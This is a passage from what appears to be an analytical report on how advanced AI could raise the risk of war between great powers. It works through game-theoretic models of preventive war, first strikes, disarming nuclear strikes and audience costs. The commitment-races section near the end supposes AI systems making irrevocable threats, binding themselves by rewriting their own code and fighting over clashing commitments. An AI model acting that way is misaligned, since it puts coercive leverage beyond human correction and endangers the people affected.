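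### Muskets, atomic bombs and the Six-Day War

AI is not the first technology to raise the prospect of a sudden shift in power. In the model that Bas and Coe built to study earlier ones, state A alone has a new weapon, and state B has a probability λ of acquiring it each year. A would win a war with probability p₁ while it has the weapon to itself and p₂ once both have it. Fighting costs the two sides c_A and c_B in that year and every later one, and δ is again the weight that a state gives to the next year relative to this one. A attacks if

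[δ/(1 − δ)] × λ × [(p₁ − p₂) − (c_A + c_B)] > 1 − p₁ + c_A.

The last bracket on the left is the power A would lose, minus the combined cost of fighting. If that is zero or negative, A never attacks, no matter how soon B will get the weapon. The right side is what peace is worth to A each year while its monopoly lasts, if B concedes everything in that time. With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.5, costs of 0.1 on each side and δ = 0.95, A attacks if B has more than about a 5 per cent chance of acquiring the weapon each year. If the costs rise to 0.2 on each side, A does not attack.

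The Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand fit the conditions for war. Northern Māori tribes obtained firearms from European ships and attacked southern tribes that had none. The northern tribes knew their large advantage was temporary because traders would soon reach the south too, and they risked little by fighting people without muskets. The wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Māori population by more than a quarter.

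The United States had a similar advantage over the Soviet Union after 1945 and did not use it. Historians usually explain this by the cost of a war, since the army had demobilised, there were too few atomic bombs, and intelligence on Soviet sites was poor. Others point to moral objections. Bas and Coe add that American intelligence expected the first Soviet test around 1953, so an attack did not seem urgent. When a rival becomes more likely to acquire the weapon over time, a state does best to put off war until the rival is close, at the risk of waiting too long. The United States rearmed within two years of the Soviet test in 1949, which suggests that it could have prepared for war earlier had it seen the need. Bas and Coe accept that their model cannot establish whether the mistaken forecast or the expected cost of war mattered more.

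Their third case is the Six-Day War of 1967. Neither Israel nor Egypt had a deliverable nuclear weapon, though Israel was much closer to one. Some historians argue, and others dispute, that Israeli leaders struck first because they thought Egyptian troop movements were the start of an attack on their nuclear programme. If that is right, the prospect of a new weapon helped to cause a war before either country had it.

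Bas and Coe chose these cases to illustrate a theory, so the cases cannot show how often new weapons lead to preventive war. They do show that the harm a state expects from fighting strongly affects whether it attacks. In none of them did a state attack a rival with a usable nuclear arsenal, which both the United States and China have.

### Attacking a programme that does not exist

The United States knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build a bomb and was unsure only about its progress. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies a harder situation, in which a state chooses whether to arm and its rival may not see the choice. If arming is always visible, there is no war, because the rival would attack a dangerous programme and so the state does not start one. If a programme might escape notice, the state may gamble on finishing it before the rival finds out, and the rival, knowing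 this, may attack without proof that a programme exists.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why such attacks often hit the wrong target. Suppose that a state loses 0.05 by arming in secret and, if it succeeds, takes 0.5 of the disputed stake from its rival. An attack would prevent the transfer, but the attacker would lose 0.1 and the target 0.2. The rival has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a programme if there is one, and attacks whenever it detects one.

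The rival's decision is difficult when it has detected nothing. Attacking lowers its payoff by 0.1 for certain, while waiting lowers it by 0.5 if a hidden programme exists. It should therefore attack if it puts the chance of a hidden programme above 0.1/0.5 = 20 per cent. Neither side can stick to a fixed choice. If the rival never attacked without proof, the other state would arm. If the rival always did, the state would gain nothing by arming, and the rival would then have no reason to attack. In equilibrium the state arms one time in three, and the rival attacks two times in three when it has found no evidence. Four out of five of those attacks hit a state that was not arming.

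The problem is worse when the attacker loses less by fighting. If the rival lost only 0.05 by attacking, it would attack without evidence when it saw a 10 per cent chance that the other state was arming, and nine out of ten such attacks would be mistakes. Better detection can remove the problem. Once the chance of discovery exceeds about 64 per cent, a state no longer gains by arming, so its rival has no reason to attack when it sees nothing.

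Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to Iraq. The United States invaded in 2003, mainly on the claim that Saddam Hussein had forbidden weapons programmes. American inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no significant stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. American leaders expected a quick victory, and the attacks of September 11, 2001 had made them more afraid of what such weapons could do. In the model's terms, they thought that war would do the United States little harm and that inaction might do it a great deal, so ambiguous evidence was enough for them to attack. Iraq could not easily prove that it had no such weapons or programmes, particularly after years of obstructing inspectors. Other motives played a part, and the war took far more lives and money than its planners had expected.

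An AI rivalry could produce similar mistakes. Since a rival's unreleased models are hard to judge from abroad, a government might attack because of a breakthrough that had not happened. Leaders would demand stronger evidence before attacking China or the United States than they did over Iraq, because attacking either would be so dangerous. The theory is more worrying for countries without nuclear weapons that host a great power's data centres, since an attacker may expect to hit one there at much less risk.

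Transparency helps less if a programme will continue whatever its rival threatens. In Debs and Monteiro's account, being watched persuades a state not to arm. Bas and Coe assume the rival will keep trying to arm, which makes transparency dangerous because the watching state can see when the rival is about to succeed and has the strongest reason to attack then. AI development is now closer to the situation Bas and Coe describe, since American and Chinese companies are openly building increasingly capable systems. Inspections would be safer if they came with an agreed limit that each government was able and willing to impose on its own companies.

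### When the pressure would be highest

Burdette and Demelash work through three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find the pressure for war greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. They judge an attack more likely if a state already has AGI and wants to keep its monopoly than if it wants to prevent a rival from gaining a monopoly.

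Bas and Coe's model suggests why a state would usually wait rather than attack. Once one state has the technology, both can observe what it does, and the holder can use it to fight more effectively and with smaller losses. A government that attacked before then would risk nuclear war over something nobody had seen. Most new technologies change the balance of power only modestly, so uncertainty about the next one is usually a reason to wait. The exception is a technology that both sides expect to be decisive and that one of them is much more likely to get, as may have been true of nuclear weapons in 1967.

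The gap between the competitors therefore matters even before either has developed advanced AI. Suppose that having advanced AI alone would raise a state's chance of winning a war by 30 percentage points, and that the balance would stay the same if both had it. If the leader has a 40 per cent chance of success next year and the laggard has 10 per cent, the laggard can expect its chance of winning to fall by 9 points. If the laggard's chance of success is 30 per cent, the expected fall is only 3 points. By this reasoning, policies that widen the American lead would give China more reason to attack, though they might also ease CNAS's worry about a Chinese surprise.

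Burdette and Demelash think an attack is less likely in scenarios like Stokes's, in which China is about to reach AGI first. More alarmed writers, such as Cotton-Barratt, start from a scenario in which change is so fast that a state sees no later chance to save itself. Burdette and Demelash do not deny that such a belief could lead to war, so the disagreement is largely about how likely leaders are to hold it. No statistical record of comparable cases supports a precise answer, so "low" is a judgement based on scenarios. Even a low probability of war between nuclear powers would justify considerable effort to reduce it.

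### Should leaders be told?

If belief in a decisive advantage tempts states to attack, experts who warn governments about AI's potential may be raising the risk of war. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws this dilemma from the RAND study. He does not think it is settled by the usual answer that keeping leaders uninformed would be crazy. Ignorance may have a calming effect, as Rendall and colleagues also recognise.

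Keeping leaders ignorant of what AI can do is an unreliable way to prevent an attack. Governments hear about AI from companies seeking contracts, from their own intelligence agencies and from one another, so if cautious experts stay silent, leaders will hear from less cautious people instead. Leaders might also discover what AI can do only when a rival is close to success. They would then have the strongest motive to attack and the least time to check the evidence or negotiate. They would also have had no reason to build the resilient infrastructure that makes an attack less rewarding.

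Leaders who dismiss superintelligence also underestimate the danger of losing control of it. Understanding that danger should make a monopoly look less valuable and an agreement more valuable, though it could also give a government another reason to stop a reckless rival.

Whether a state would attack depends a lot on what experts tell its leaders. Experts can warn that AI may become extremely powerful without claiming that the first country to build it will rule the world. Honest experts would also explain that a lead might not last, that an attack might delay the rival's program only briefly, and that the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

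## First-strike advantage and the fear of being attacked first

A government with no interest in preventive war may still attack if it thinks its rival is about to. The rival may be just as peaceful and frightened. Thomas Schelling analysed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), also a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980). In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be content for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he expects the householder to, and the householder, knowing this, has a reason to shoot first.

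### When fear is enough to justify an attack

The danger depends on how much a government gains by striking first. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a government in two invented cases. Under "strong retaliation", the victim of a first strike can still do great damage in return. Under "weak retaliation", the strike destroys most of the weapons the victim could use to retaliate.

| Outcome | Strong retaliation | Weak retaliation |
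|---|---|---|
| Neither side attacks | 0 | 0 |
| Only this government attacks | −40 | −10 |
| Both attack | −70 | −55 |
| Only the rival attacks | −100 | −100 |

Let q be the probability that the rival attacks. Waiting is then worth −100q on average. With strong retaliation, attacking is worth −40(1 − q) − 70q, which is better than waiting only if q is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent. With weak retaliation, attacking is worth −10(1 − q) − 55q, and the threshold falls to 2/11, or about 18 per cent. Peace is still the best outcome for both governments, and neither has become more aggressive. But a government that puts the chance of being attacked between 18 and 57 per cent now does better by attacking, whereas before it did better by waiting.

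Schelling states the general rule by comparing two mistakes. With strong retaliation, a government loses 40 by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful, and loses 30 by waiting when the rival was about to strike (the difference between −100 and −70). It should attack if the odds of being attacked, q/(1 − q), are greater than 40/30. With weak retaliation, the loss from attacking needlessly falls to 10 and the loss from waiting wrongly rises to 45, so odds above 10/45 are enough.

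Fear of attack does not necessarily build on itself as each side worries about the other's worries. Schelling tested this with a model in which each side has a fixed chance, known to both, of attacking for no good reason, such as a blunder. If retaliation would be strong, a 20 per cent chance is too low to justify attacking first. Each government can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so the risk stays at 20 per cent. If retaliation would be weak, the same chance is high enough to justify attacking first, and both sides attack for certain. This happens even if only one side is prone to blunders, because its rival attacks to protect itself and the blunder-prone side, foreseeing this, attacks too.

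Fear builds on itself when governments respond to it gradually. A frightened government can order its forces to act on weaker evidence of an attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and may do the same. Suppose each side's chance of a mistaken attack is 2 per cent plus half the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 4 per cent. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 20 per cent, and if each adds all of the other's chance, they keep rising.

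Both sides would gain by agreeing to be less quick to conclude that they are under attack, but Schelling doubted that they could enforce such an agreement. It would depend on how commanders interpret evidence in a future emergency, which inspectors can't learn by looking at radars. Software that sorts warning data would make inspection harder still, because someone could change how much evidence it requires without changing anything visible. Schelling preferred steps that a rival can observe, such as making one's own forces less able to attack by surprise, or even helping to pay for the rival's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the vault, and argued that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it.

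### When no peaceful division is safe

In Schelling's game, a government that is sure of its rival's peaceful intentions has no reason to attack. Powell shows when the advantage of striking first is so large that even this reassurance fails. Suppose a state wins a war with probability p + f if it attacks and p − f if its rival attacks first, and that war destroys a fraction d of the stake. The state will attack unless it already has at least (p + f)(1 − d). Its rival will attack unless it has at least (1 − p + f)(1 − d). Together these demands exceed the whole stake if

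2f(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy a fifth of the stake, no peaceful division can satisfy both states when f is above 0.125. Suppose the two states are evenly matched and f is 0.2, so that whoever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each can expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the stake by striking first, and no division gives both of them that much.

They would still be better off dividing the stake equally than going to war, because each can expect only 0.4 from a war in which each is equally likely to strike first. But a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the first-strike advantage, which cuts its own chance of winning from 70 per cent to 30 per cent. Powell treats this as a sudden shift in power, like the one that causes preventive war, except that the state brings it about by waiting.

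As with preventive war, the condition cannot hold if war destroys half of the stake or more, because f cannot be more than 0.5. But Powell assumes a war is equally destructive whoever starts it. A nuclear strike that disarmed the victim would spare the attacker most of the destruction. If each side could expect striking first to leave it with more than half of the stake after all its losses, no division would satisfy both.

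### How a few hostile governments can frighten the rest

Governments also have to guess what kind of rival they face. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) models two leaders who each know their own reluctance to attack but not the other's. Most leaders in the model want security, so they would keep the peace with a peaceful rival but attack one that was about to attack them, while a few would attack in either case.

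An example that meets the model's conditions shows how much harm those few can do. Two evenly matched states share a stake equally, so peace is worth 0.5 to each. War reduces each state's payoff by 0.38, and striking first raises a state's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.9. Attacking a peaceful rival is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.38 = 0.52, minus the leader's reluctance, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.39. Only leaders whose reluctance is below 0.02, about 5 per cent of them, would attack a rival they knew to be peaceful.

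That 5 per cent chance of meeting a hostile leader makes attacking slightly more attractive to everyone else. Leaders with a reluctance of up to about 0.04 now attack too, which brings the share who attack to 10 per cent. The higher risk leads others to attack, and the share rises to 15 per cent, then 20, until every leader attacks. War is certain, although all of them would have preferred mutual peace. The fears compound, unlike in Schelling's first model, because leaders differ in how much danger they will tolerate, and each small increase in danger is enough to make some of them attack.

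The result is fragile. It requires every leader to be willing to attack when certain of being attacked. If reluctance ranged up to 0.6, a third of leaders would never attack, and the chain would stop at about 9 per cent. The result is just as sensitive to the first-strike advantage. If striking first raised the chance of winning to 0.87 instead of 0.9, nobody would attack a peaceful rival, and the chain would never start. A modest improvement in offensive technology could thus do great harm if the first-strike advantage were already close to the level at which the chain starts, and almost none otherwise.

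Peaceful governments can also break the chain by visibly not preparing for war. In another version of the model, a state has to mobilise before it can attack, and its rival can see whether it has. With the numbers above, about 90 per cent of leaders do not mobilise, and the chance of war falls to about 10 per cent. Their restraint reassures a frightened rival, though it risks leaving them unprepared if the rival is hostile. If two frightened leaders both mobilise, each takes the other's preparations as a bad sign and they fight.

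This remedy works for tanks and troop trains but much less well for cyber-attacks, because a state cannot easily prove that it has not broken into its rival's networks, and access gained for spying may also allow sabotage.

### Could AI make a disarming strike possible?

For the United States and China, the advantage of a nuclear first strike depends mainly on whether the victim could retaliate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani calls this second-strike capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker seeking to remove that capability would have to stop the victim from launching as soon as its sensors detected the attack. It would also have to track every missile submarine and destroy them all within minutes, while finding and destroying any mobile launchers on land.

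China and Russia have mobile launchers, but the United States, Britain and France do not. Better vehicle tracking would therefore weaken China's deterrent but not America's. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, reports that researchers consider such tracking plausible. According to the essay, a moderately sized group of radar satellites could almost continuously watch most of the areas where mobile missiles are likely to operate. AI would help by searching far more images than human analysts could.

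The newsletter writer pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike practical. New sensors would find submarines and launchers. More precise missiles would destroy them with fewer civilian deaths, which would make an attack easier to justify politically. Missile defences would then intercept the missiles that survived, so the strike would not have to destroy every weapon.

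Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, also warn that autonomous weapons, such as swarms of small drones, could attack command centres or nuclear weapons very quickly. Such weapons could do serious damage without clearly crossing the line into nuclear war, leaving the victim unsure how to respond.

Some of this effort is already being made in the name of defence. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes American interest in "left of launch" operations, which disable an enemy's missiles before launch. The term appeared in a 2014 memo between US Army and Navy chiefs about missile defence, and the military is increasingly adding AI to the systems that predict launches. The United States may want this ability only to stop an attack that has already been ordered, but to a rival it would look the same as the ability to disarm that rival without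 warning.

### Why retaliation would probably survive

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues makes the most thorough case that nuclear deterrence would survive even superintelligence. Part of the argument is that a successful first strike would require too many things to go right. Suppose an attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of six submarines at sea and a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 mobile launchers. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 44 per cent. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation under real conditions, so it would have little reason to trust its own estimate.

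An attack on command systems could avoid this arithmetic, because one success might block the launch of many weapons. But the American system can't be shut down at a single point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites an estimate that it consists of more than 200 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Having so many parts also gives an intruder more places to start. Fearon recommends isolating them from outside networks much more rigorously and sending orders with the help of random codes printed on paper, which no amount of computing power can guess if each code is used only once. He also points out that a cyber-attack on communications would have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the victim recovered.

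AI could also help defenders. Fearon presumes that any leap in offensive hacking would bring a similar leap in defence, such as the ability to find and disable a rival's intrusions quickly. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 argument that bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command offers opportunities as well as risks.

The defender has many other ways to make an attacker's task harder, such as building decoys, keeping bombers in the air and moving its launchers at random. If sensors could track submarines throughout the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy vessels could not follow. Countries can also counter missile defences. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a country that no longer trusted its missiles to get through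 could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or smuggle them into its rival's cities. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, seems to be partly a response to American missile defence.

Fearon mostly treats a disarming strike and a near-perfect defence as separate problems, but pimpale's argument depends on combining them. A strike that destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal and a defence that stopped 95 per cent of the remaining missiles would together let through only one missile in 400. Fearon's answer has to rest on weapons that don't arrive by missile. It is a good answer, because no government could be sure that it had found every device on the seabed or in a shipping container.

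Fearon's case is weaker for the years before such countermeasures are in place. Submarines and tunnels take a long time to build, and a rival's sensors might improve faster. Some of the countermeasures are also dangerous. Nuclear weapons hidden in foreign cities could fall into the wrong hands, and missiles that need no contact after launch cannot be called back. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent may bring new risks, though he expects the efforts to succeed.

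### When a false belief is enough

Few leaders would risk their country on a disarming strike in peacetime, and Fearon thinks such an attack is unlikely. He is more worried about mutual fear in an intense crisis or the early stages of a war. In the same volume, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more in such moments than its actual capabilities. Miles Brundage warns that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

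No state can test a disarming strike in advance, which makes this worse. Uncertainty about whether the strike would work discourages the attacker, but it doesn't reassure the defender, who can't count on the strike failing. The defender also learns little from its rival's silence, because a state that had discovered how to track submarines would keep quiet to stop the other side from changing how it operated them.

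Recent wars may encourage leaders to overestimate what AI can do. In 2026 American and Israeli bombing killed Iran's supreme leader and much of its security leadership, and The New Republic attributes part of the success to AI-assisted intelligence. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and an attacker that missed a few of its leaders or missile sites could try again the next day. If the target had nuclear weapons, missiles that survived the first strike might destroy the attacker's cities.

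A government that feared for its arsenal would not necessarily attack. A Chinese first strike would leave enough American submarines at sea to destroy China, so pre-emption would make little sense even if China's own forces were vulnerable. China would be more likely to disperse its launchers, prepare to fire on warning or let commanders launch without further orders. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the mere impression of vulnerability to push states towards such hair-trigger alert, where they would have to take ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Dispersing launchers makes them safer, but a state would also disperse them before attacking. If American leaders thought China was preparing to attack, they might see a reason to strike while they could still find some of the launchers.

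### Conventional attacks that look nuclear

AI is more likely to create a first-strike advantage in conventional war, where an attacker can gain a lot without destroying all the enemy's forces. Fearon notes that American bases and ships in the western Pacific are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles, and that better targeting could help China disable them at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He expects AI to favour defenders in the longer run, because invading troops have to cross open ground or water under fire. Widespread hacking might also discourage attacks by making commanders doubt that complicated plans would work. But even a temporary advantage could tempt one side to attack in a crisis, and the fighting could then threaten nuclear forces that neither side had meant to target.

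Some military systems serve both nuclear and conventional purposes, which strategists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and conventional missiles, and China's DF-26 missile can carry either kind of warhead. A state might attack the satellites to blind its enemy's conventional defences. The enemy would also lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack, and would have to decide whether one was coming.

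Suppose a government in a conventional war thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is preparing a nuclear strike. It then loses several warning satellites. If a rival planning a nuclear strike would attack the satellites 90 per cent of the time, and one fighting only a conventional war would do so 20 per cent of the time, the government should raise its estimate to 19 per cent. That is far below the 57 per cent needed to justify an attack when retaliation is strong, but slightly above the 18 per cent needed when retaliation is weak. Entanglement is therefore much more dangerous if a disarming strike seems possible.

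Separate systems would make the problem rarer but would not remove it. If conventional wars damaged nuclear warning systems only 2 per cent of the time, such damage would be stronger evidence of a nuclear attack, but a government would face this choice by accident only a tenth as often.

The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons following AI-generated targeting plans could hit nuclear-related sites and provoke nuclear retaliation. It says India launched an attack of this kind during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such attacks need not escalate that far, though one case is weak evidence of the odds in a longer war. Software that ranks targets by military value may well put radars and communications shared by nuclear and conventional forces near the top, because destroying them would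 badly damage the conventional forces. A government could instruct the software to spare those targets, but its rival could not easily check, and its own commanders would have to fight an enemy that still had some of its most useful equipment.

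## Threats that cannot be taken back

A government that expects an attack has a reason to strike first, but in many confrontations, a government that is sure its rival will not back down may do best to back down itself. Each side therefore wants to convince the other that it cannot back down, and the surest way to do so is to make backing down impossible.

### The game of Chicken

Chicken takes its name from a contest between two drivers who speed towards each other until one swerves and loses. Both would rather lose than crash. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first.

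| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A does best to drive straight if it thinks B is less than 10 per cent likely to do the same, and to swerve if it thinks B is more likely than that. In the symmetrical equilibrium, each driver goes straight one time in ten, so they crash in about one game in a hundred.

Schelling pointed out that A can win by throwing its steering wheel out of the window where B can see it. B then has to choose between losing 1 and losing 10, so it swerves. This works only if B notices while it can still steer. If B throws out its own wheel at the same moment, neither driver can prevent a crash, even if the cars are still a mile apart.

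A crisis over Taiwan's chip factories could go the same way. Suppose China announces that its navy will stop any ship carrying advanced chips from the island, and the United States announces that its navy will escort those ships. If one government made its announcement first, the other could still look for a response that avoided a confrontation, but if both made them on the same day, each would have to back down in public or risk a naval battle.

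### Public threats and the price of backing down

Public opinion can make it hard for a government to take back a threat. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, models a crisis in which two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, the penalty for retreating from a public threat. These costs grow as the crisis continues.

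For example, suppose a leader would lose 20 by conceding the disputed issue and 50 by going to war. At first the leader prefers to concede. If each week of public confrontation adds 10 to the loss from backing down, that loss reaches 50 after three weeks, and from then on the leader prefers war. A rival whose loss grows by only 2 a week would lose 26 by retreating at that point, so it still has good reason to retreat. But if the rival's loss also grows by 10 a week, both leaders come to prefer war at the same time. They then fight a war that either could have avoided by conceding at the start and losing 20, because each kept waiting for the other to concede.

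A public threat can therefore prevent a war or cause one. Leaders who care little about the issue will hesitate to take such a risk, so a threat gives the rival evidence that the leader cares about the issue, which a private assurance would not. But the threat may also make a leader willing to fight over an issue that had not seemed worth a war.

In Fearon's model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Visible differences in military strength have no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both governments took them into account when they decided to enter it. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* makes a similar argument about nuclear weapons. When two states enter a crisis that both could have avoided, they tend to be well matched, and the signals they send during it decide the outcome. If that is right, an American lead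 in computing power would be a poor guide to which side would back down in a crisis over AI.

Backing down is also less attractive when power is shifting. According to *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the peace that follows to last. A government that expects its rival to return next year with better AI and larger demands has less reason to accept that cost.

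### Spending, mobilising and delegating

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways of making a threat believable. Leaders can tie their hands, creating costs that arise only if the threat proves empty, or sink costs, which they bear immediately whatever happens later. If the leader in the example spends 10 on moving troops, war would still bring a further loss of 50 and conceding a further loss of 20, so the leader would still rather concede. The spending impresses the rival only because a leader who cared less would not have spent the money. A public vow that raises the loss from conceding by 40, to 60, would make the leader prefer to fight.

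A leader loses nothing by making the vow if the rival gives way, but loses the 10 whatever the rival does. Tying hands is therefore the more tempting method, but also the more dangerous one, because a leader who has misjudged the rival can no longer back down without losing much. By the same reasoning, a government that spends heavily on data centres shows that it values AI, but the spending does not make it harder for that government to compromise in a crisis.

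Mobilising an army both costs money and makes retreat harder. In July 1914 it also left the other side very little time. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July. Tsar Nicholas II of Russia wanted to mobilise only against Austria-Hungary, but his generals warned that a partial mobilisation would disrupt their plans for a full one, and on 30 July he ordered full mobilisation. Russia could have kept its mobilised army behind the frontier for weeks. Germany's only current war plan did not allow such a pause, because it required the army to seize the Belgian city of Liège within days and to defeat France before Russia was ready.

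Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. The same day, Kaiser Wilhelm II, who had heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, asked to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

The timetables' role in causing the war is disputed. A German railway general later insisted he could have turned the army round, and the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the leaders of 1914 understood what mobilisation would mean when they ordered it. Even so, the German plan had removed the option diplomats most needed, which was to mobilise and then wait.

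A leader can also hand the decision to somebody else. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, note that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons in certain circumstances. An enemy could not count on preventing retaliation by killing the president, and both the enemy and the president had to worry that an officer might be less cautious than a head of state.

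### Do publics punish empty threats?

The best evidence for audience costs comes from surveys. The political scientist Michael Tomz found in 2007 that respondents disapproved of imaginary leaders who failed to carry out a threat, even after he took account of their views on the policy itself. Respondents called such leaders inconsistent and incompetent, and said the leaders had damaged their own credibility.

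Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for the same reaction in real crises since 1945 and found almost no cases of it. They found no clear example of the most convincing kind, in which a public that had opposed military action punished its leader for threatening it and not following through. The Suez crisis of 1956 involved the clearest ultimatum of the period, yet they classify it as a case in which the threatening government backed down and escaped punishment.

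Where the public did seem to hold its leaders to a threat, it usually already wanted a hard line. In 1898 the British government published its uncompromising letters to France over Fashoda, a disputed post on the Nile, and some observers thought it had deliberately made backing down harder for itself. But the British public had been furious as soon as it heard of the French advance, and the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was more flexible than his voters. Such a government would have lost public support for giving way even if it had never made a threat.

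Defenders of the theory answer that leaders avoid threats they may have to withdraw, so audience costs can shape their behaviour even though they are rarely visible. Snyder and Borghard accept part of this, but reply that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that a threat can commit a leader only if the leader runs some risk of punishment.

Their other objection is that leaders seldom want to tie their hands. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no threat that committed a government to something it was not already resolved to do. Leaders preferred to warn of unspecified "grave consequences", or to promise a response at a time and place of their choosing. When they wanted to retreat, they could say that the rival's action was not quite the one they had warned against, or that circumstances had changed. The Reagan administration dropped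 a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there.

Nuclear threats follow the same pattern. *Standoffs*, a study of nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, reports that states have rarely made explicit nuclear threats when demanding something from a rival. *How to Assess Nuclear Threats in the Twenty-First Century* rejects a media count of 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. Most were frightening hints or gestures, and the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces did not change. The one serious exception came in early autumn 2022, when public and secret evidence indicated that Russian commanders were preparing for the possible use of smaller nuclear weapons.

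All this makes it less likely that leaders' own statements would draw them into a war over AI. But a rival may not believe a sincere warning if it is vague. German leaders discounted Russia's warnings in July 1914 for much the same reason. A Chinese or American leader who really would fight to stop some development in AI might be able to convince the other side only with an explicit threat, which is the hardest kind to withdraw.

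### Committing before learning enough

If the first side to commit wins, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, describes how this might affect AI systems that choose their actions purely by expected consequences. Such a system would threaten others whenever it expected them to submit, and would submit to credible threats itself unless it expected that to damage its reputation. It would gain by committing early, before it had learned much about the others or thought carefully about what to demand.

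Haste makes a collision much more likely. If two governments each bind themselves at a random moment in the coming year, and each needs a month to discover what the other has done, the chance that both commit before either finds out is about 16 per cent. If they each commit at a random moment in the first two months instead, the chance rises to 75 per cent.

Threats that cannot be taken back can lead to conflict even when both sides mean well. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing bullies severely, but they define bullying slightly differently. When they meet years later, their commitments require them to fight.

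This can happen even when each side demands only what it considers fair. Suppose A can gain up to 5 without reducing B's gain of 10, and each further unit for A reduces B's gain by 2. One respectable standard of fairness, the Nash bargaining solution, is the deal with the highest product of the two gains, which gives A 5 and B 10. Another, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain, which here means about 6.7 each. If A has sworn to accept no less than 6.7 and B no less than 10, no deal can satisfy both.

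Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent systems that saw the danger might commit themselves while they were less wise than they would later become. They would all be better off if everyone waited, but each would still gain by going first. Ruinous threats are rare among people, but AI systems might differ because, unlike people, they could bind themselves by rewriting their own code. Kokotajlo gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy but, fortunately, could not make the threat binding.

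*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an essay from April 2025, argued that a superintelligence could escape the pressure to commit first by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to a weaker claim, that the scheme might prevent disaster when the two sides' demands overlap only slightly.

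Softer commitments would also reduce the damage. If B demanded 10, A could agree with probability just under two-thirds and otherwise refuse. B's expected gain would then be slightly below the 6.7 that A thinks fair, so B would have no reason to insist. If B insisted anyway, they would fail to agree about a third of the time instead of every time. Another option is a rule such as "drive straight unless the other driver has already thrown out the wheel", which prevents crashes but lets a rival that knows the rule exploit it by throwing out its wheel first.

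Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, and it applies poorly to present governments, which argue internally, change leaders and find excuses. A rising state cannot make a binding promise for the same reason that a government can escape from a foolish threat. A technology that let governments bind themselves reliably would make both promises and threats binding, and its effect on peace would depend on which they used it for.

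### Handing the decision to a machine

The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear retaliation with a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, described in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026). Once officials had switched it on, radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a link to the country's leaders. If it had none, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. Some form of Perimeter may still be active.

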